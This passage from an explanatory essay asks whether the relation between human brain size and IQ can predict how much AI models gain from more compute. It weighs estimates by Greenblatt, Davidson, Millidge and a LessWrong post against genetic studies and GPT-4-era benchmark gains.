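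These people may also gain less from size than a species adapted to larger brains would. The genes that control development evolved alongside brains of roughly average size, so they may be slightly mistuned for an unusually large one. AI developers can, and usually must, retune a model when they enlarge it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, lists five things that must all work before extra size helps: the training objective, the data, the network's architecture, the method of adjusting its parameters, and the computing infrastructure.

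### From size to ability, and from ability to offspring

Yudkowsky separates two steps in evolutionary arguments about brain size. Extra brain tissue may increase ability, and extra ability may increase the number of surviving children. Natural selection responds only to the combined result. At 16 points per doubling, a 10% larger brain adds about 2 IQ points. Selection favours the larger brain only if those 2 points bring enough extra children to outweigh the extra deaths in childbirth and the extra food needed. Von Neumann had only one child, so even extraordinary ability needn't lead to many descendants. If human brains stopped growing, the reason could be that larger brains added little ability or that added ability brought few extra children.

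Yudkowsky doubts that childbirth was what limited human brain size. Many mothers survive the birth of a baby with a large head, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution. But childbirth can limit brain size even if the risk rises only gradually with head size.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use over a longer period. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Instead, over millions of years, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in the brain's design made extra tissue more valuable,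 much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

This is reasonable evidence that larger brains brought some benefit while they were growing. It is weaker evidence that better design was the reason, because a richer diet would also have made large brains easier to sustain. Yudkowsky himself says we can infer very little from the history about how much a larger brain of unchanged design would gain. He also accepts that the benefits may have levelled off recently, which would fit Hawks's report that brains shrank during the last 10,000 years.

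### Millidge's puzzle

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that most progress in AI had come from better software and that hardware mattered less. Developers have since improved models a great deal by making them larger, and scaling laws can describe the gains. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts data. In a typical scaling law, each doubling of the model's size cuts the avoidable part of the loss by roughly the same percentage.

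Millidge applied this to people in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). Among people of the same sex, a brain at the 99th percentile is 1.46 times the size of one at the 1st. If each doubling in size cut avoidable errors by 5%, to take an illustrative figure, the larger brain would make less than 3% fewer of them. Yet according to Millidge, people three SDs above the average IQ make most intellectual advances, while those three SDs below it struggle with simple problems. The puzzle is how brains so similar in size can produce such different results.

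The puzzle depends on the assumption that brains follow scaling laws similar to those of artificial networks. When a commenter asked for reasons, Millidge cited Suzana Herculano-Houzel's comparisons of neuron counts across species. Those comparisons support a general link between neurons and ability, but nobody has measured a loss for a monkey or a person. Millidge's 2026 essay is also more careful about AI, saying that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of training data.

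Even if the assumption is right, a scaling law describes networks that differ in size and little else. Brain size explains about 9% of the variance in IQ, so human differences contradict the law only if brains vary in nothing but size. Millidge offers four possible answers, and thinks the truth is mainly a combination of harmful mutations and small gains that unlock many tasks.

### Small gains might unlock many tasks

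A slightly lower error rate can greatly improve the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and any mistake ruins the answer. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will solve the problem 8% of the time. At 97% per step, the success rate is 22%. If many valuable tasks are like this, scaling laws for loss greatly understate what a larger mind could accomplish.

Long tasks can magnify small differences in accuracy, but this doesn't explain where those differences come from. If brain size alone determined accuracy, people with the largest brains would solve the most problems, however much long tasks magnified their advantage, and the correlation between size and scores would be close to 1. The actual correlation is much lower, so something other than brain size must cause most of the differences in accuracy.

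Comparing models that differ only in size could provide evidence for this answer. If the number of tasks they can do rises faster and faster as their loss falls, small reductions in loss let a model do many more tasks. The pattern may depend on the subject. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) points out that ordinary scaling laws average over varied test material, and that some areas may improve faster than others. Millidge similarly argues in the 2026 essay that a model that gets better at predicting random web pages may barely improve at new mathematics, because its training data contain so little of it.

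### Human differences might be small

Test makers choose problems that some people can solve and others can't. They leave out problems nobody can solve and the many things nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation. An IQ test could therefore spread people widely along a scale that covers only a small part of the possible range of ability.

If this is right, the estimate of 33 IQ points per doubling stays the same, but each point represents less ability. A person with twice the brain volume could outscore 98% of people and still be only a little more capable on a scale that also included mice and much larger minds.

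Millidge thinks this is part of the explanation but not all of it, since some humans can invent new technology and others can't. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* replied that small differences in ability can lead to very unequal results. If each SD of ability doubled a scientist's output, someone three SDs above average would produce eight times as much as the average scientist. Big differences in achievement therefore don't prove big differences in ability.

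A test that worked for people, other animals and AI models would help settle this. If everyone from the 1st to the 99th percentile of IQ fell within a narrow band of scores, human differences would be small in the relevant sense. The choice of tasks would still affect the answer, because no list is obviously the fair one.

### Harmful mutations might cause most differences

Every child is born with some new mutations. Most do nothing, but some do slight harm, and natural selection takes many generations to remove them. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, call the result mutation-selection balance, in which harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them. Everyone therefore carries some harmful mutations, called a mutation load. Intelligence may be especially vulnerable because so many genes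 affect it. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* attributes this argument to Penke and colleagues, who called such a trait a large target for mutations.

Suppose each child receives one new harmful mutation, and each mutation reduces its carriers' number of surviving children by 1%. Mutations then accumulate until selection removes one per person in each generation, which happens at 100 mutations per person. The number varies by chance from person to person, with an SD of about 10. If each mutation lowers IQ by one point, this variation alone would give IQ scores an SD of about 10 points.

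Now suppose that doubling a brain adds 30 points, and that brain size varies by 9.5% and is unrelated to the mutation load. Compare this population with another species that has the same brain design and the same average load, but brains three times as large:

| Cause | Spread of scores among people | Share of variance among people | Gap between the two species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 4.1 points | 8% | 48 points |
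| Harmful mutations | 10 points | 44% | 0 |
| Everything else | 10.4 points | 48% | 0 |

Mutations matter far more than size for differences between people, but they lower both species' averages equally. Size is therefore responsible for the whole gap between the species, even though it explains only 8% of the variance among people. One of Millidge's commenters similarly said that the noise cancels out when we compare species averages. Real species also differ in design, so comparing humans with chimpanzees isolates the effect of size much less well. Yudkowsky thinks better design accounts for most of the difference between them.

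The example shows that returns to size could be large, not that they are.

The researcher Carl Shulman listed several causes of human differences other than brain size in a forum comment on eukaryote's *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* (2019). Apart from mutation load, he suggested:

- Motivation. A child who pays more attention to learning, play and language has less attention for other things.
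- Side effects of selection on other traits. A gene variant that protects against disease might spread even though it slightly impairs the brain.
- Resistance to diseases that damage the brain. Microbes keep evolving, so no single set of resistance genes stays best, and people continue to differ.

Shulman argues that these causes can make people differ without producing arbitrarily large differences between species. Nobody can have fewer than zero harmful mutations, and a child can't be more than fully attentive. But a brain or an artificial network can, in principle, keep doubling in size.

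Motivation is the most debatable item. One of Millidge's commenters argued that a child who constantly rotates shapes in their head will get very good at it, so genes can affect ability by changing what a person practises. Millidge replied that general ability is largely separate from interest in any one subject.

### What genetic studies have found about mutations

An early study of protein-altering mutations, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between their total number and cognitive ability. Studies with much larger samples have since found one. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 76,783 UK Biobank participants and found lower average g in those with damaging variants in genes that tolerate damage poorly.

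Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants affect reasoning scores. They studied 438,285 people and estimated scores from other information for those who hadn't taken the test. Damage to any of these genes was associated with lower scores, typically by 4 to 15 IQ points. This is the direction the mutation answer predicts, since random damage to a working system rarely improves it. But only about one participant in 200 carried such a variant, so the 26 genes explain roughly 0.1% of the variance in scores.

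Even across all protein-coding genes, damaging rare variants explain little of the variance in IQ. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, found that these variants explained 1.4% of the variance among British four-year-olds, and they cite an estimate of 1% for adults. At age 4, the most disruptive variants had almost four times as large an effect near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top, but this difference had disappeared by age 16.

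Most DNA doesn't code for proteins, so these figures leave out much of the possible load. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the whole genomes of 347,630 people to study 34 traits. On average, protein-coding variants accounted for about a fifth of the heritability due to rare variants. If that were true of intelligence, the 1% for adults would imply that rare variants explain about 5% in total. This estimate is very rough, partly because the team left out the rarest variants.

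Hill and colleagues reached a much higher estimate from about 20,000 Scots, many of them related. Common genetic markers explained 23% of the variance in g, and variants that those markers miss, including rare mutations and larger rearrangements of DNA, explained another 31%. But the team inferred the 31% from how closely relatives resemble each other, and a shared environment can inflate such estimates even after adjustment. Wainschtein and colleagues read the DNA directly in many more people. Averaged over their 34 traits, rare variants accounted for 20% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and common ones for 68%. Education was an outlier, with rare variants accounting for 43% of the heritability the team could trace to DNA, so their share may be above average for mental traits too.

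Rare mutations therefore seem to cause some of the differences in intelligence, but probably not most of them. Common variants could add to the mutation load if selection is too weak to remove them, though many may do no harm overall. The mutation answer would gain support if researchers found that, for most variants, the version that lowers scores is newer and also reduces health or fertility.

The argument about size doesn't depend on whether mutations explain the other 92% of the variance, because any cause unrelated to size could explain it. The mutation explanation matters more for how well a brain of human size could work. In the example, someone with no harmful mutations would score 100 points above average if the effects kept adding up, which is doubtful. Millidge suggests that real people fall well below what their brain size allows. An artificial mind of human size might then outperform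 people, although its own design flaws could have the same effect as mutations.

### People might differ in architecture

Finally, Millidge suggests that some people's brains are better designed and get more ability out of the same number of neurons. If so, the return to size would vary from person to person, and the average slope would understate what the best design could gain from a larger brain.

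Millidge considers major differences in design unlikely, because brain scans should have revealed them and because they would tend to divide people into distinct types, whereas IQ scores follow a smooth bell curve. One commenter proposed that people differ instead in something like a network's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each new example changes the model. In a brain, a comparable setting might be how strongly the timing of two signals changes the connection between two neurons. Many genes could each alter such settings slightly, which would produce a bell curve. Millidge agreed that this was more likely than differences in design.

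Variation in design should spread people's scores more widely at larger brain sizes, because a good design would benefit more from the extra tissue, but the effect would be hard to see within the human range. If the differences between designs grew in proportion to the logarithm of size, starting from a brain a thousandth as large as ours, a 20% larger brain would widen the spread of scores by only about 3%. Detecting that would take a sample of tens of thousands of people.

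AI researchers could study the question more directly by training thousands of small networks that vary in size by about 10%, each with slightly different settings and some random faults. They could also train networks that differ only in size, to measure the true return to size. Comparing the two groups would show how well the slope formula recovers that return when size explains little of the variation. It would also show whether faults or settings better reproduce the human pattern, in which scores form a bell curve and have a correlation of about 0.3 with size.

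## Greenblatt's estimate of the gain from a tenfold increase in size

Until someone trains those networks, one way to estimate what a much larger brain would gain is to extend the human slope far beyond human sizes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, did this in a footnote to a post from June 2025. He took the correlation between brain size and IQ as 0.3 and one SD of brain size as 12%. A brain has to grow by 12% about 20 times over to become ten times larger:

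ln(10) / ln(1.12) = 2.303 / 0.1133 = 20.3

If each of those steps adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, a tenfold increase in brain size adds 6.1 SDs, or 91 points. About one person in two billion scores that far above average, so an average person whose brain grew tenfold would rank with the four or so highest scorers alive.

Greenblatt wanted a figure for AI, where scale is usually measured in effective compute. This is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, a tenfold increase in compute would give a gain of about 6 SDs. He then considered several reasons why the two might not be proportional.

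### From brain size to computing power

The compute needed to train a model depends on its size and on how much data it learns from. A model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much arithmetic for each piece of data. Developers who want the best result for their money also train it on about twice as much data, so training takes four times as much compute. By the same rule, ten times the compute is enough for a model only 3.2 times larger. If making a brain ten times larger corresponds to making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much data, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is half of 6 SDs, or 3 SDs.

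That halving may go too far. People with larger brains don't have more experience than other people, so the human slope measures the effect of size with the amount of data held fixed. AI developers can increase size and data together, which should help more. Greenblatt gives this as a reason his original estimate of 6 could be too low.

Synapses might also increase faster than volume, because a larger brain gives each neuron more neurons to connect to. If their number rises with the square of volume, a 12% larger brain has 25% more synapses, and it takes only ten such steps to reach ten times as many. The gain per tenfold increase in synapses is then 3 SDs. Greenblatt also tries a case halfway between, in which a 12% larger brain has 19% more synapses. He writes that this gives 5 SDs, but on his own inputs the answer is 4:

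0.3 × ln(10) / ln(1.19) = 4.0

Perhaps he averaged 6 and 3 and rounded up.

His evidence for extra synapses is that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than people. But larger brains also tend to have fewer neurons per gram, and the two differences could cancel out. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a comparison of primates that found a constant number of synapses per unit of brain volume. If the same is true among people, synapses are proportional to volume and the original estimate of 6 SDs needs no correction for extra synapses.

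Finally, a brain ten times larger does ten times as much computation per second of thinking, whereas ten times the training compute produces an AI model that does only about three times as much. Greenblatt therefore thinks 4 to 5 SDs is more accurate for a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The main text of his post gives a wider range of 2 to 6 SDs. Combining the adjustment for data with the halfway case for synapses would give the bottom of that range.

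### What AI models had gained by 2025

Greenblatt puts little weight on any of these figures, because AI models improved much more slowly with scale. He compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, on exams that people also take, and converts their percentiles into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which makes the gain roughly 1 SD per tenfold increase.

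Three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, fit the same rate. Each did about 1 SD better than the one before in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest for American high school students. Each probably also had about ten times as much effective compute as its predecessor for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises solving problems.

The comparison is rough. People who apply to law school are more alike in ability than the general public, so an SD among them is a smaller difference than an SD of IQ. But GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on one exam, which may have hidden part of its gain. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved faster, by perhaps 2 to 4 SDs for each tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt is wary of that figure because it comes from a single training run, and performance within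 a run can rise misleadingly fast.

All these models are now old, and by late 2026 the leading models score at or near the top of such tests, so human percentiles can no longer measure how much each new model improves. That makes it hard to check Greenblatt's accompanying prediction that AI would move closer to the brain's rate of return once it was well beyond human ability.

Greenblatt's overall guess is that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs, along with some gain in speed and in the number of copies that developers can run. The human brain data raise this guess slightly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses it to describe what AI might gain from a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of growth at the recent rate of tenfold a year. The gain would be about 7 SDs at 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase,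 compared with 24 to 30 SDs at the 4 to 5 SDs per tenfold increase that Greenblatt derives from brains.

### The correlation and the spread

Before any adjustment for data or synapses, the estimate depends only on the correlation between brain volume and IQ and on how much brain volume varies between people. This table gives the gain from a tenfold increase in brain volume, in SDs of IQ, for the main published correlations and two assumptions about that variation.

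| Correlation | Where it comes from | One SD of volume is 12% | One SD of volume is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | UK Biobank, two-minute test, with controls | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.24 | Healthy people in the 2022 meta-analysis | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.30 | Greenblatt's figure, and a good estimate for well-measured intelligence | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.40 | Gignac and Bates's preferred figure | 8.1 | 10.7 |

The right-hand column is higher because the same correlation implies a steeper slope when brain volume varies less. Greenblatt's spread of 12% is too wide for healthy adults. With UK Biobank's spread of 9.5% and a correlation of 0.30, the gain from a tenfold increase in size is 7.6 SDs, or 114 points, so his estimate is too low on these two inputs.

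The highest figures are the least plausible. If a tenfold increase in brain size added 10.7 SDs, men's larger brains would put them about 7 IQ points ahead of women, and tests don't show a gap that large. The estimate of 3.9 SDs is also poor, because a two-minute test understates the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence.

### Davidson's use of the same slope

Two years earlier, Davidson had used human brain sizes to help forecast how quickly AI would progress. He wanted to know how much more training compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy to AI that can do all of it. After a few hours with the literature, he concluded that a 10% increase in brain volume might raise IQ by about 4.5 points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points.

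He then supposed that someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of the work and someone with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of it. An AI model would have to be ten times larger to gain those 110 points, and it would need 100 times the training compute if its data grew in proportion to its size. The increase in compute falls to ten times if the relevant IQ range is only 70 to 125, or if the model, like a person with a larger brain, gets no extra data. If both are true, it falls to about three times.

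The calculation uses the full observed slope of 4.5 points per 10% increase in brain size, so it assumes that brain size causes all of the association. If half of it is causal, a tenfold increase in size adds 55 points, and a gain of 110 points would take a model 100 times larger and 10,000 times the compute.

Davidson worried instead that AI doesn't acquire skills in the order people do. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Astral Codex Ten's summary of his report makes the same point about AI that writes coherent, well-spelled essays when some people can't. Davidson therefore raised the estimate he drew from this evidence to a factor of between 100 and 1,000, and gave it a weight of three on a scale from one to five. His best guess from all the evidence was a factor of about 10,000.

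Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks by about 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated data his model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That error was about the speed of progress, so it isn't evidence for or against his use of brain sizes. The same article favors extrapolating AI benchmark results, which it treats as better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

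### From the median person to a genius

*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, does the reverse calculation, estimating how much larger an ordinary brain would have to be to match the ability of a world-historical genius.

The post assumes that differences in brain size explain 5% of the variance in intelligence. Size alone then produces a spread of √0.05, or 0.224, times the actual spread of intelligence. To produce all of it, brains would have to vary 1/0.224, or 4.47, times as much as they do. The number of neurons in the cortex has an SD of at most 17%, and multiplying this by 4.47 gives 76%. In a population of ten billion, the most able person should be about 6.5 SDs above the median, so that person's "effective neuron count" would be:

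1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median

The figure converts all of the genius's advantages, including better connections and better education, into the number of extra neurons that would have the same effect, so the genius needn't have more neurons than anyone else.

In this model, each SD of intelligence corresponds to the same number of neurons, 76% of the median count. This can't hold over such a wide range, because someone 1.3 SDs below the median, with an IQ of about 80, would have an effective neuron count of zero, and about 9% of people would have a negative count.

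On a logarithmic scale, each SD multiplies the count instead of adding to it, so the count can never reach zero. An SD of 17% is 0.157 in natural logarithms. Multiplying that by 4.47 gives 0.702, and 6.5 SDs of that size come to 4.56. Since e^4.56 is about 96, the genius would have about 96 times the median count instead of six times.

Tickybob writes that the conclusions aren't sensitive to the share of variance that size explains. That is roughly true on a linear scale but not on a logarithmic one:

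| SD of neuron number | Variance explained | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2.7 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5% | 3.9 times | 16 times |
| 17% | 15% | 3.9 times | 14 times |
| 17% | 5% | 5.9 times | 96 times |

The 96 also comes from combining two different measures. The 5% is for brain volume and the 17% is for neuron number, which is only loosely related to volume. One report of the Danish counts gives a correlation of 0.56 between the two. If that is right, and volume predicts test scores only because it correlates with neuron number, then neuron number explains about 16% of the variance in scores instead of 5%, and the genius's count falls to 13 times the median.

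If training compute rises with the square of model size, a model 6 times larger needs 36 times the compute, and one 96 times larger needs about 9,200 times. Tickybob notes that a 36-fold increase is slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and infers that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few years at most. At the tenfold annual growth that Forethought reports, the 36-fold increase would take about a year and a half and the 9,200-fold increase about four years, so the larger figure weakens Tickybob's inference but doesn't overturn it.

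### Three curves that fit the same people

With Greenblatt's 12% spread, about 95% of people have brains between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average size. A tenfold increase in size is 20 SDs, ten times the distance from the average to the top of that range. Very different curves can fit the people in that range equally well. The three below all have Greenblatt's slope at the average brain size. In the last column, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

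| Brain size | Straight line | Logarithmic curve | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times average | +10 points | +9 points | +8 points |
| 2 times average | +40 points | +28 points | +20 points |
| 10 times average | +357 points | +91 points | +36 points |

The curves differ by one point at the edge of the human range, but at ten times the average brain size the highest prediction is ten times the lowest.

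A large study could tell these curves apart within the human range. If the logarithmic curve is right, researchers would need about 12,000 people with well-measured IQs for an 80% chance of ruling out one of the others. UK Biobank has scanned more people than that, but its short tests make curvature harder to detect. Even a clear result would only show how the curve bends near the average, and returns could still follow the logarithmic curve up to a doubling in size and then level off.

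The logarithmic curve is still the most sensible default. The straight line has the same flaw as tickybob's linear model, because it predicts that someone with no brain would be only 40 points below average. The curve of diminishing returns is harder to dismiss than the straight line.

### How much of the slope is causal

Greenblatt names two reasons why larger brains might be correlated with higher scores without causing them. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers scores in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built. Ageing can't explain much, because the correlation also appears in children and in adults in their twenties. Mutations are a more serious problem because siblings inherit different ones, so even a comparison within families can't rule them out.

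Using UK Biobank's spread in brain volume, the gain from a tenfold brain falls from 7.6 SDs to about 3.8 if half of the slope is causal. The plausible range for the causal share, a quarter to three quarters, gives 1.9 to 5.7 SDs. Greenblatt's inputs would give 3 SDs.

This also makes the choice between the rows of the sensitivity table less important. The sibling and genetic studies estimate the effect of size directly, at about 0.13 to 0.23 SDs of score per SD of size before adjusting for genes with several effects. If a better test raised the population correlation from 0.30 to 0.40, the increase in slope might not be causal.

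Counting only the causal effect of brain size brings the human estimate much closer to the gain observed in AI models. If a tenfold increase in brain size causes a gain of 3.8 SDs, and a model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, then the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 1.9 SDs. Greenblatt found a gain of about 1 SD for models up to 2025. Both figures are so uncertain that there may be no real difference between them. The agreement could also be an accident, because it depends on treating a larger brain as though it had also received more data.

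### Units of IQ outside the human range

IQ has no natural unit, which matters more the further we extrapolate. In the comments on tickybob's post, niplav contrasted two models of how the brain produces ability. In an additive model, good connections can make up for a shortage of neurons. In a multiplicative model, each component multiplies the effect of the others, so one very bad component makes the whole brain work badly. Adding many small influences tends to produce a normal curve of ability, while multiplying them produces a long tail of exceptionally able people. Tickybob replied that IQ scores are close to normal, which favours the additive model, but Mo Putera pointed out that the scores are normal because test publishers make them normal.

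Putera is right that the finished scores can't decide between the models. The normal distribution of IQ is therefore compatible with very different meanings of a 6 SD gain:

- If each SD adds 15% of an average person's ability, someone 6 SDs above average is 1.9 times as able.
- If each SD multiplies ability by 1.5, that person is 11 times as able.
- If each SD doubles ability, that person is 64 times as able.

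Within the human range, a score at least gives a person's rank. Someone 3 SDs above average outscores all but about one person in 740. Beyond roughly 6.5 SDs there is nobody left to outrank, so the 8.0 and 10.7 in the sensitivity table don't correspond to any group of people. Greenblatt guesses that human variation reaches its limit about 7 to 9 SDs above the median.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. Researchers could instead measure something with a natural unit, such as the time a mind needs to solve a fixed set of problems, or the share of a large set of tasks it can complete. They would have to choose the problems or tasks, but they could then compare a person, a chimpanzee and a neural network on the same scale. Nobody has estimated the human slope in such units.

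### Brains tuned for average size

The human slope might also understate what a larger mind could gain, because an unusually large human brain may have settings suited to a smaller one. A species that had evolved with large brains would not have this handicap. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it only weakly supports a higher slope, because people with unusually small brains would have the wrong settings too. If the harm is the same on both sides of the average, it lowers scores at both ends and leaves the slope through the middle unchanged. Scores would then fall steeply towards the smallest brains and level off among the largest. In UK Biobank the relationship seemed to weaken at both extremes, which doesn't match that pattern, though few people have brains that extreme.

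Near the best setting, the harm from a mismatch usually grows with the square of the mismatch. Suppose the mismatch lowers IQ by 1 point in a brain 2 SDs from average, which would be almost impossible to notice. At 20 SDs it would lower IQ by 100 points, more than the 91 that Greenblatt's slope adds. Enlarging a human brain tenfold without changing its settings might therefore make it no more able. If the slope predicts anything that far from average, it predicts the gain for a brain whose settings have changed to suit its size.

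That is closer to the situation of AI developers, who retune a model whenever they enlarge it. Davidson suggests that AI might gain more from size than people do, both for this reason and because a larger network can carry out more steps of calculation in sequence.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a rough check on the estimate, since evolution has tuned chimpanzee brains to their own size. Davidson estimates that the human brain has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's. At 6.1 SDs per tenfold increase, a brain a third as powerful as ours should score 2.9 SDs below the human average, an IQ of about 56. If only half of the slope is causal, the predicted IQ is 78. People with either score can usually hold a conversation, which chimpanzees can't do.

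Better design could explain the shortfall. Davidson guesses that better design was worth another threefold increase in size, which would put chimpanzees 5.8 SDs below us at the full slope. Alternatively, returns may be steeper between their size and ours than among people, perhaps because language needs a brain of a certain size. The two explanations have opposite implications for the value of size, and comparing two species can't distinguish between them.
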